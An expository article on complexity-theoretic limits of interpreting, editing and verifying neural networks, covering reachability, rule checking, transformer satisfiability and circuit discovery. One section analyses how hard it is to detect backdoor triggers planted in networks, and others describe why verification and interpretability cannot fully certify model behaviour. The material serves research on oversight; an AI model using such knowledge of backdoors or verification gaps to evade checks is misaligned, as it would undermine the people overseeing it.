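# Computational complexity limits on reading, editing and verifying knowledge inside trained neural networks

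## What it means for a task on a neural network to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. This article covers its application to trained neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models. Someone who holds such a network can print every number in it, run it on any input and alter any part of it. Complexity theory can help determine whether that person can also find out, with reasonable time and memory, which part of the network produces a behaviour, whether an edit can change one fact and leave the others alone, or whether a rule holds on every possible input.

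Theorists have proved that no efficient general method exists for many of these questions, provided that certain widely believed conjectures are true. The proofs matter most to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, because much of the field's appeal comes from having full access to the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) argue in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that full access does not translate directly into efficient answers. They collected statements from neuroscience, linguistics and AI expressing the hope that artificial networks would be easier to understand because researchers can observe and perturb every part of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

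### The network, and the knowledge in it

A neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network of such units is a ReLU network. Training sets the weights and biases. The units' outputs on a particular input are called activations. Large language models contain similar layers along with other components, often with a smoother rule in place of the ReLU.

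ReLU units can compute logical operations when their inputs are 0s and 1s. A unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND, because it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A unit with one weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes NOT. Networks of these units can therefore compute any logical formula, and many hardness proofs start from this fact.

"Knowledge in a network" has three senses that are easy to confuse. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In the first sense, the network contains this fact if its answers show it. In the second, it contains the fact if someone can decode it from the activations, typically by training a small extra model, called a probe, to predict the capital from them. In the third, it contains the fact if the answer depends on identifiable weights, so that changing those weights changes the answer.

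A hidden unit might compute a quantity but have outgoing weights of zero, so that a probe could recover the quantity perfectly although no answer ever depends on it. An answer might also depend on a fact spread across so many weights that no small set of them carries it. Below, "reading" means finding the part or code that carries a piece of knowledge, "editing" means changing the knowledge by altering weights, and "verifying" means deciding whether a stated property of the network holds.

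### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Suppose a bank's neural network receives 100 yes/no answers about a loan applicant and outputs "approve" or "refuse". Running it on one applicant takes a tiny fraction of a second, but checking a claim about all possible applicants by running it on each one would take far too long. With n yes/no inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, so each added question doubles the number. For n = 100 there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ cases, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

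When inputs can be any real number, there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many cases to check. On any input, each unit is either on (positive) or off. Once an analyst fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods for linear inequalities handle quickly. But k hidden units allow up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so although the weights determine every answer, finding it this way requires a separate computation for each pattern.

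A cleverer method than checking each case in turn might skip nearly all of them, and practical tools often do. Complexity theory is about whether any method can skip enough of them on every network.

### Reading, editing and verifying as yes/no questions

Theorists usually study decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. Each of the three tasks can be stated as a decision problem using "there is" and "for all".

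Suppose the bank wants its network to refuse anyone with an open bankruptcy. Verifying this means checking whether the network refuses *every* possible applicant with an open bankruptcy, so it concerns knowledge in the sense of answers. In the general form used by Wurm (2026) in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, linear inequalities define a region of inputs A and a region of outputs B, and the question is whether every input in A leads to an output in B.

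Reading concerns parts of the network. For example, *is there* a set of at most 50 units such that, *for all* applicants x, those units alone give the same decision as the whole network? Adolfi and colleagues call such a set, together with the connections among its units, a circuit. This question is global because it covers every input. The local version drops the "for all" and requires agreement on only one given applicant.

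An editing problem is about whether a suitable change to the weights exists. For example, *is there* a change to at most ten weights such that, *for all* applicants x, the new network approves x if x has an open bankruptcy and a guarantor, and otherwise gives the same decision as before? Wurm's "Repair" problem, which has the same form, is to change at most k parameters so that all inputs in a region A give outputs in a region B.

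Finding the smallest circuit, which is what an interpretability researcher wants, is at least as hard as answering the yes/no question of whether a circuit with at most 50 units exists. This is because any procedure that finds the smallest circuit also answers that question.

### The complexity classes

A problem is in the class **P** if some algorithm solves every instance of it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat P as the class of efficiently solvable problems. This is only a rule of thumb, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a fixed power, but fixed powers of n do grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

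**NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. In Sudoku, for example, filling in the grid can take an hour, but checking a filled grid takes seconds. The bank's question "is there an applicant with an open bankruptcy whom the network approves?" is in NP. The certificate is such an applicant, and checking it means running the network once. **co-NP** contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked certificates. The bank's verifying question is in co-NP, since a single wrongly approved applicant refutes the rule. If the rule holds, nobody knows of a certificate that is always short and always quick to check.

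To compare the difficulty of two problems, theorists use a *reduction*, an efficient translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. The classic starting point is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not-b or c", is true. Wurm shows how to turn any formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals each into a ReLU network with n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further units. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the network outputs the number of clauses that this setting satisfies, and no fractional input gives a higher output than the best setting of 0s and 1s. The output can therefore reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method that is always correct about whether a network's output stays below m would thus also give a fast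 way to decide satisfiability.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined similarly for other classes. Membership in a class gives an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and hardness for the class gives a lower bound. Several natural questions about neural networks have a known upper bound but only a conjectured lower bound.

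The reading and editing questions contain both "there is" and "for all", so they don't fit the usual pattern of certificates. Suppose a consultant gives the bank ten new weights and claims that they do the job. Checking that claim for all applicants is itself a co-NP question. Problems of the form "there is a p such that for all x" make up the class **Σ₂ᵖ**, and those of the form "for all x there is a p" make up **Π₂ᵖ**. These two classes form the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, in which each level adds one more alternation of quantifiers. For example, asking whether every input has some small perturbation that changes the network's classification is a question of the Π₂ᵖ form. Wurm derives such placements from a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. For ReLU networks with fixed weights, a property lies no higher in the hierarchy than the number of alternating blocks of quantifiers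 over inputs.

Some questions have a number as their answer instead of yes or no, such as what share of all possible applicants the network refuses. **#P** (read "sharp P") is the class of problems that count certificates. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows how many bankrupt applicants the network approves also knows whether it approves any. Checking demographic parity, a fairness standard that compares approval rates between groups, is also a counting problem. Wurm expects the counting versions of the simpler verification problems for ReLU networks to be #P-complete, but does not prove it.

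Sontag's theorem applies only when the weights are known constants. In an editing problem the weights may be the unknowns, and then an unknown weight multiplies an activation that depends on other unknown weights. For example, if a network uses the same weight w in two successive layers and the editor wants the input 1 to give the output 2, the editor must solve w² = 2. The solution is √2, which a certificate cannot state exactly as a fraction. The class **∃ℝ** (read "exists R") contains every problem that reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

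*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) places ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, but most researchers consider it unlikely because no short certificates are known for its complete problems. For editing, the upper bound depends on which values the new weights may take. Wurm places Repair in Σ₂ᵖ if the weights must come from a finite grid. If they may be arbitrary real numbers, the upper bound is a class one level above ∃ℝ. Repair's completeness for these classes is a conjecture in both cases.

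A problem that takes exponential time may still be manageable if the exponential part depends only on some quantity k that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit sought. The problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (in the class **FPT**) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. A **W[1]-hard** problem has no such algorithm unless a standard conjecture fails. The difference is large even for modest numbers. With n = 1,000 units and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · n steps finishes in about a million steps, while trying every set of 10 units means trying about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

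### What the proofs assume

Reductions, and the NP-completeness results that rely on them, are proved unconditionally. Concluding that an NP-complete problem has no efficient algorithm requires an unproven assumption, and the results on neural networks do not all use the same one.

The most familiar assumption is **P ≠ NP**, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. It also implies that co-NP-complete problems, such as the general form of the bank's verifying question, have no efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI systems might soon settle it.

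The speculation arose because Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-produced proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about how many additions and multiplications computing certain polynomials requires. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists have regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. It does not automatically imply P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out. Software had checked Anthropic's proof by then, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

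Experts disagree on how close the P versus NP question is to being settled. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, according to Basu and Sabin. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks a proof still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. A proof of P ≠ NP would make the theorems that depend on it unconditional. If P = NP were proved instead, those theorems would no longer rule out polynomial-time algorithms, though Basu and Sabin note that the proof might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

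Some results need a slightly stronger assumption, that **NP is not contained in BPP**. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient randomized algorithm can solve with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired, so for practical purposes BPP is as good as P. Many theorists suspect that BPP equals P, which would make this assumption equivalent to P ≠ NP. Hardness results for networks with random noise on their weights can rest on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP.

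At higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, claims that one problem is strictly harder than another depend on the hierarchy not collapsing, meaning that its levels are distinct. The parameterised results depend on the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1]. This conjecture implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

**Cryptographic assumptions** state that instances drawn at random by a specified procedure are hard, for example that no efficient algorithm can usually factor the product of two large random primes. The assumptions discussed so far concern algorithms that must solve every instance, so a problem can count as hard even if almost all of its instances are easy. Encryption needs a stronger guarantee, because a cipher that an attacker can break for 99 keys out of 100 is useless even if the last key is very hard to break. A theorem based on a cryptographic assumption can show that every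 efficient method of analysis will fail on nearly all networks produced in a certain way.

Cryptographic and worst-case hardness results cannot replace each other. Wurm compares them for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. A cryptographic theorem can rule out efficient detection, but only for backdoors planted by one particular construction. A worst-case theorem covers the whole detection problem, though many instances could still be easy.

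### What a worst-case theorem rules out

If a task is NP-hard for a class of networks and P ≠ NP, then no method for the task is efficient, always right, and applicable to every network in that class, whether people or machines carry it out. NP-hardness does not rule out methods that give up one of these properties. A method may take exponential time in the worst case but still finish quickly on most of the networks people use it on. It may sometimes answer "don't know" or be wrong. Or it may handle only a restricted class, such as networks designed so that a risk score can never fall when a risk factor rises.

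Adolfi and colleagues state that, under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm for their circuit problems errs in only "a small number of cases" or is right with high probability. In this literature, a small number of errors means polynomially many among the exponentially many instances of a given size. A method that failed on one network in a thousand would make vastly more errors than that, so the theorem does not rule it out. "High probability" refers to the algorithm's own random choices on each instance, including hard ones, not to the chance of drawing an easy network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for tractable methods by using knowledge of a problem's structure or by restricting the architecture.

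A hardness theorem describes how the computation a task requires grows across an infinite family of instances, not how hard the task is for any single network. For one fixed network and one fixed question, some trivial program always prints the correct answer, although we may not know which program it is. The proofs also rely on artificial hard instances, networks constructed to encode a formula or a graph, and researchers disagree about how much trained networks resemble them.

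## Proofs about verifying what a network does on every input

In verification, as in the example of the bank's rule about open bankruptcies, a network's knowledge means the answers it gives. The proofs that verification is hard use networks that evaluate logical formulas.

### Writing a formula as a network

Wurm's formula network is easiest to follow on a small example. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (a or b or not-c).

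The formula has n = 3 variables and m = 2 clauses, so the network has 3 inputs and 4·3 + 2·2 + 1 = 17 further units. An input of 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", but the network also accepts any other real number.

Twelve of the 17 units compute the values of *literals*, which are variables and their negations. If z is the input for the variable a, two units together give the value of a, and two more give the value of not-a:

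value of a = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

value of not-a = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The value of a is 0 until z reaches ½, then rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value of not-a is 1 for z at or below 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½, so both are 0 at z = ½.

Each of the two clauses is handled by a pair of units. The pair takes the sum s of the clause's three literal values and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum at 1. The last unit adds the clause values.

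| Input (a, b, c) | First clause: sum, then capped | Second clause: sum, then capped | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), satisfies both clauses | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1), falsifies the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.3) | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1.6 |

On inputs of 0s and 1s, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. The last row shows an input with values in between, (0.8, 0, 0.3). Rounding it to the nearest 0s and 1s gives (1, 0, 0), where the output is higher. Rounding (with ½ going down to 0) never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing. Every other clause contributed at most 1 before rounding and contributes exactly 1 afterwards.

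The output therefore stays at or below m − 1 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. In the example, the claim "the output never exceeds 1" is false because (1, 0, 0) gives 2. With all eight possible clauses on a, b and c, every setting falsifies exactly one clause, so that network of 29 units never outputs more than 7. The two networks use the same building blocks and differ only in the number of clauses and the wiring.

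Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete, and a program can build the corresponding network in time proportional to the formula's length. Verifying a bound on a ReLU network's output is therefore co-NP-hard.

### The first proofs and the simplest hard networks

The literature usually states this result for *reachability*, the opposite question of whether some input in region A has an output in region B. If B is the set of forbidden outputs, such an input is a counterexample to the safety claim, so reachability is NP-complete while verification is co-NP-complete.

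In their 2017 paper on the verification program Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues claimed that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate. A certificate must be short, and they did not show that a suitable input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the units, which takes one bit per unit. Given the pattern, linear programming, the standard method for linear inequalities, can quickly determine whether a suitable input with that pattern exists. Standard facts about linear programs then imply that whenever a suitable input exists, one with a short description does too.

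The hardness half of the proof had an error in one component. To force each input x to be close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues used the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), which was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only for such inputs. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the expression equals 0, so the component wrongly accepts 0.2. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere in between. Katz and colleagues also corrected the error in a later version.

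Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, a result they first published as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their construction restricts each of the n inputs to the range from 0 to 1. The network adds up the inputs' distances from ½ and, for each clause, subtracts ReLU(1 − s), where s is the number of true literals in that clause. The output can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, the only values at distance ½ from ½, and no clause subtracts anything. For the example formula, the network uses 8 hidden units and outputs 1.5 at (1, 0, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 0, 1).

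The problem also stays NP-hard when weights and biases are limited to three values, namely 0, one fixed negative number and one fixed positive number. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on depth or finely tuned weights, and ordinary networks easily meet these minimal conditions. It does depend on the number of ReLU units, because if that number is capped at a constant, an algorithm can try every on/off pattern in polynomial time.

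### How the quantifiers set the difficulty

Most properties that someone might want to verify are more complicated than a bound on one output. Wurm gives a general method for placing them in the polynomial hierarchy. For a ReLU unit with weighted input sum z and output y, the following holds:

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0).

Joining these statements for all units gives a logical formula whose length is proportional to the size of the network. The formula contains only additions, multiplications by known constants and comparisons, and it is true exactly when the unit values are those the network computes from the input. Adding the property to be checked gives a sentence that Sontag's theorem covers, so its quantifiers give an upper bound on the property's level. The unit values are extra variables, but they add no alternation because the input determines them.

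The unknowns may be inputs or changes added to inputs, but not weights, so the method does not cover repair or uncertain weights.

A property with a single "for all" is in co-NP. Many properties of practical interest have this form, and the formula network shows that they are also co-NP-hard.

Two networks are *equivalent* if they give the same output on every input. A bank that replaces its network with a smaller one might want to check this. To prove that checking equivalence is hard, Wurm adds a unit to the formula network that computes ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where M is the old output. The new output is 0 on every input if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable. Checking whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 therefore decides satisfiability. Interpretability researchers often describe a network by a simpler program, and checking such a description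 on every input is co-NP-hard even when the description is just "it always outputs 0".

*Non-interference* means that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input, such as an applicant's religion. It reduces to checking whether two copies of the network are equivalent when they receive the same public inputs but separate secret inputs. Hardness can be proved by treating every input as secret, since non-interference then means that the network is constant. Wurm considers the exact property too strict for trained networks, because any correlation between the secret and the training data will usually violate it slightly. A more useful version requires each possible output for one group to have a counterpart within distance δ in another group. This condition has the form "for all x there is an x′", so checking it is in Π₂ᵖ, and Wurm conjectures that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

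*Inversion resistance* concerns whether someone who sees an output can work out the input. The decision problem asks whether all permitted inputs with outputs in a region B lie within a distance δ of each other. A "yes" for a small δ is bad for privacy, because the output then reveals roughly what the input was. Two inputs more than δ apart with outputs in B prove a "no", and Wurm shows that the problem is co-NP-complete for ordinary straight-line distance and several other distances. The hardness proof starts from a reachability problem and adds an input t, between 0 and 1, that the network ignores. If some x leads into B, then so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are a distance of 1 apart, so the answer for δ = ½ is "no". If no x leads into B, the answer is "yes" because there are no inputs to compare. The proof therefore depends on outputs that never occur. Only outputs that do occur matter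 for privacy, and whether the problem stays hard for those is open.

### Checking rules that researchers extract from a network

For about three decades, researchers have developed algorithms that summarise a network as a list of rules. Many of these algorithms rely on randomness and approximation, so an extracted rule may be wrong on some inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to determine whether such a rule holds on every input.

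A rule has the form "if the input meets condition φ, the output meets condition ψ". The simplest rules limit individual inputs to ranges, as in "if income is below 20,000 and debt is above 10,000, the score is below 0.3". *Oblique* rules allow linear inequalities over several inputs, such as debt exceeding half of income. *M-of-N* rules count conditions, as in "if at least two of these three warning signs are present, the score is below 0.3". *Monotonicity* rules state that the output does not fall when certain inputs rise. Checking whether a ReLU network satisfies a rule is co-NP-complete for each of these types.

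The proof that the problem is no harder than co-NP uses a certificate to refute a rule. For an M-of-N rule, the certificate states which of the conditions hold, on which side of each inequality the input and output lie, and which units are on. What remains is a system of linear inequalities, which an efficient algorithm can solve, so the hard part is finding the right certificate.

Two further questions concern only the list of rules. The first is whether the rules contradict each other, meaning that no ReLU network could obey them all. The second is whether they leave any output undetermined. Both questions are co-NP-hard even for rules about ranges, but they are trivial for monotonicity rules. Every constant function obeys every monotonicity rule, so the rules never contradict each other and never determine the output.

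In the same paper, Wurm proves that, regardless of computing time, a finite list of range, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output on every input only if the network is constant. Any non-constant network has a small box of inputs on which the output has a constant slope and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly inside this box gives a different network, but every output it produces there is one that the original network also produced in the box, so it obeys the same rules. A finite list of such rules can be correct and useful, but it cannot replace a network whose output varies continuously. The argument does not apply to a list that only has to predict the final decision, such as "approve" or "refuse".

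### Why finding a backdoor trigger is harder

A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph, that makes a network output the attacker's chosen class whatever the rest of the input shows. In Wurm's version of the problem, the analyst knows which inputs the trigger would overwrite (the patch), which values each of them may take (the alphabet) and the target class. The question is whether *there is* a setting of the patch that makes the network output the target class *for all* values of the other inputs.

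If the alphabet is finite, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The trigger serves as the certificate, and checking that it works is a co-NP problem. To prove hardness, Wurm adds a second output, fixed at m − ½, to the formula network and makes it the target class. The network predicts the class with the larger output, so it predicts the target whenever at least one clause fails.

In the example above, the second output is always 1.5. Suppose the patch covers a and b, with the alphabet {0, 1}. Setting both to 0 leaves one clause that is true only when c is 1 and another that is true only when c is 0. The first output therefore never exceeds 1, and the target class wins for every value of c, so the patch (0, 0) is a trigger. For a general formula, a trigger exists exactly when some setting of the patched variables makes the formula unsatisfiable whatever the other variables are. Deciding whether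 such a setting exists is a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

The proof fails if the patch may take any real value. For example, the formula "u or not-u or u", with u in the patch, is true whether u is 0 or 1. The first output is therefore 1, which exceeds the fixed output of ½, so no trigger exists over the alphabet {0, 1}. At u = ½, the variable is neither true nor false, and both the literal and its negation have the value 0. The first output then drops to 0, and the target class has the higher output. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has shown whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Digital images store each pixel as one of finitely many values, so the finite version better matches the triggers an attacker could use.

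Robustness verifiers answer questions with a single "for all", such as whether every small change to a given image leaves its class the same. If a polynomial number of such queries were always enough to find a trigger, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Detection methods such as Neural Cleanse therefore use heuristics to search for candidate triggers and test each one. Methods that search over continuous values are known to report "triggers" that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that values such as ½ in the example might explain this. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is a single artificial formula, not an analysis of false alarms on trained networks.

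The definition also requires the trigger to work on every input in the specified region, so a backdoor that succeeds on 99% of images would not count as a trigger, even though it would be a serious threat.

### Rounded arithmetic

The proofs so far treat a network's numbers as exact, but real hardware rounds them to a fixed number of bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the standard problem, reachability with linear inequalities as the specification, stays NP-complete for both fixed-point and floating-point numbers. The hardness proof carries over because its components use only weights such as 0, ½ and 1 and sums no larger than the size of the formula, which fit into very few bits.

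Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying rounded networks can be PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the specifications, which in that proof could refer to individual bits of the input and output, rather than to rounding itself, as many readers had. Their own results show that the number of bits must also be a separate part of the question. With bit-level specifications, the problem is then PSPACE-hard, but it is only NP-complete if the network arrives already rounded. The difference arises because writing "one million bits" takes only a few digits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question. For fixed-point numbers, they prove a matching upper bound, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The exact complexity for floating-point numbers with exponents of any size is open.

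Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that a guarantee proved for a network in exact arithmetic can fail when the network is run with rounding, as it is in practice. According to Alsmann and colleagues, verifiers that model the rounding need not be asymptotically slower than those that ignore it, at least for linear specifications.

### Transformers

The networks above have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, reads texts of varying length, which changes what can be verified. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that accept or reject sequences of symbols. They asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence. Verifying a rule reduces to this question. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a valid value, one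 checks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule. Some interpretability questions have the same form, such as whether a given set of warning words always makes a spam filter reject a message.

| Length of the input | Arithmetic | Is there an accepted input? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
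| At most n, measuring cost against n | Any computable kind | NP-complete |
| At most n, measuring cost against the number of digits in n | Any computable kind | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in general |

*Undecidable* means no algorithm answers correctly on every instance, however long it runs. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Unlike the results for NP and co-NP, the undecidability results don't depend on an unproven conjecture, and neither does the conclusion that a NEXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

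The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether tiles from a finite set can fill a triangle of some size, given a prescribed first and last tile and rules about which tiles may lie side by side or above one another. A text can list the tiles row by row. Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that computes each tile's row and column from its position in the text. It then uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, to compare each tile with its neighbours. The transformer accepts exactly the correct tilings, so a general verifier for transformers could solve every such puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

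If the transformer accepts any text, trying all texts in order of length will eventually find one. But no algorithm can always establish that the transformer never accepts.

Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable because it leaves finitely many texts. Fixing the number of bits has a similar effect because the transformer can then use only finitely many different numbers, so it produces the same output for certain very long texts as for shorter ones. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such a transformer accepts any text, it also accepts one of at most exponential length. They prove this by cutting out stretches of text that do not affect the output. The argument assumes that the position codes eventually repeat, as they must when the number of bits is fixed. Letting precision grow even logarithmically with length makes the problem undecidable again.

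Deployed models have a maximum input length and fixed-precision arithmetic, so the undecidability theorem does not apply to them. The remaining problem is finite, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ possible inputs of full length. The hardness proofs also assume that attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Practical models use softmax, which spreads the weight over all positions, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same hardness results hold for it.

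### Counting failures and claiming that there are none

An analyst may ask how often a network fails, not just whether it ever does. In the formula network example, six of the eight yes/no inputs give the output 2, because the formula has six satisfying settings. Counting a formula's satisfying settings exactly is #P-complete, so counting the yes/no inputs that produce a given output is too. With real-valued inputs, the answer is a volume instead of a count. Wurm expects computing it to be #P-complete, but this remains unproved.

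An approximate answer is easy to get if the analyst can draw inputs at random from the right distribution. About 18,500 samples are enough to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, no matter how large the network is or how many inputs it has. If 3 million random samples contain no failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a million.

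"The model never does X" is a much stronger claim. Suppose the bank's network, with its 100 yes/no inputs, wrongly approves exactly one combination of answers. The chance that 3 million random tests include that combination is about 2 in 10²⁴, but an applicant who knows the combination can enter it. The theorems on verification concern this kind of claim. A single counterexample refutes it, so passing random tests, however many, does not prove it.

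They also assume that X has a precise definition. For the bank, X is a linear inequality on one output. But nobody has a formula that separates forbidden outputs from permitted ones for a claim such as "the model never helps anyone build a weapon", so a verifier can't check that claim.

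## Proofs about finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Interpretability researchers often start with a behaviour, rather than a stated property to verify, and want to find the part of the network that produces it. Many hypothesise that a network implements each capability in a small subnetwork, and they look for it by removing or overwriting neurons and watching the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are. In nearly all of them, knowledge in a network means the parts on which its answers depend.

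The networks here are multi-layer perceptrons (layered ReLU networks) whose final output is 0 or 1. A circuit must include the input and output neurons (units), and its size is the number of neurons in it. Removing a neuron means the other neurons receive 0 from it.

### The questions, on a ten-neuron network

A small network, an instance from one of the hardness proofs, helps illustrate the definitions. Its single input is 0 or 1, and one input neuron passes it on. Four neurons, A, B, C and D, stand for people, and each copies the input. Four more, AB, AC, BC and CD, stand for pairs of people who know each other, and each computes the AND of its two people. The output neuron adds up the pairs, subtracts 2, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. On input 1 the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and on input 0 it is 0 − 2 = −2, so the network's output always equals its input.

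A *sufficient circuit* gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. On input 1, any sufficient circuit needs three working pairs. The neurons A, B, C, AB, AC and BC provide them, and together with the input and output neurons they form a circuit of 8 neurons, the smallest possible. Deleting AB from the full network leaves another sufficient circuit, which has 9 neurons and contains all four people and the pairs AC, BC and CD. Theorists call this circuit *minimal* because no smaller part of it is sufficient, and reserve *minimum* for the smallest sufficient circuit in the whole network.

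*Ablation* is the problem of finding at most u neurons whose removal from the full network changes the output. On input 1, removing C is enough, because only the pair AB remains. Removing D changes nothing.

*Clamping* holds at most u neurons at a chosen value to change the output. On input 0, holding A, B and C at 1 switches on three pairs, and the output becomes 1.

*Patching* overwrites neurons' activations with the values they had on a different input. The analyst runs the network on each input x in some set and replaces the activations of at most k neurons with those recorded on an input y, aiming to make the network produce the output it gave for y. Researchers often prefer patching to ablation, which sets activations to 0, because 0 is an arbitrary value that a neuron might never take in normal operation.

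A *necessary circuit* is a set of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing the set disables all of them. On input 1, C alone is a necessary circuit, and so is the set of AB and AC, although neither AB nor AC belongs to every sufficient circuit.

*Robustness* concerns redundancy, namely whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a given region H of the network. If H consists of the four pair neurons, the output on input 1 stays the same if any one of them is removed but changes if any two are.

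Each question has a local and a global version, and the global versions can have very strict conditions. For example, a set of neurons counts as a global ablation only if removing it changes the output on every input.

### How hard the questions are

The table gives the classifications that Adolfi and colleagues proved. W[1]-hardness, in the last column, means that the problem is believed to stay intractable even when the network is shallow and the set being sought is small.

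| Question | Given inputs (local) | All inputs (global) | Small depth and small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | W[1]-hard |
| How many are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Do at most u neurons change the output when ablated? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | W[1]-hard |
| Do at most u neurons change it when clamped? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | W[1]-hard |
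| Do at most k patched neurons produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | W[2]-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | W[1]-hard |
| Does the output survive any k removals in H? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | coW[1]-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open | Open |
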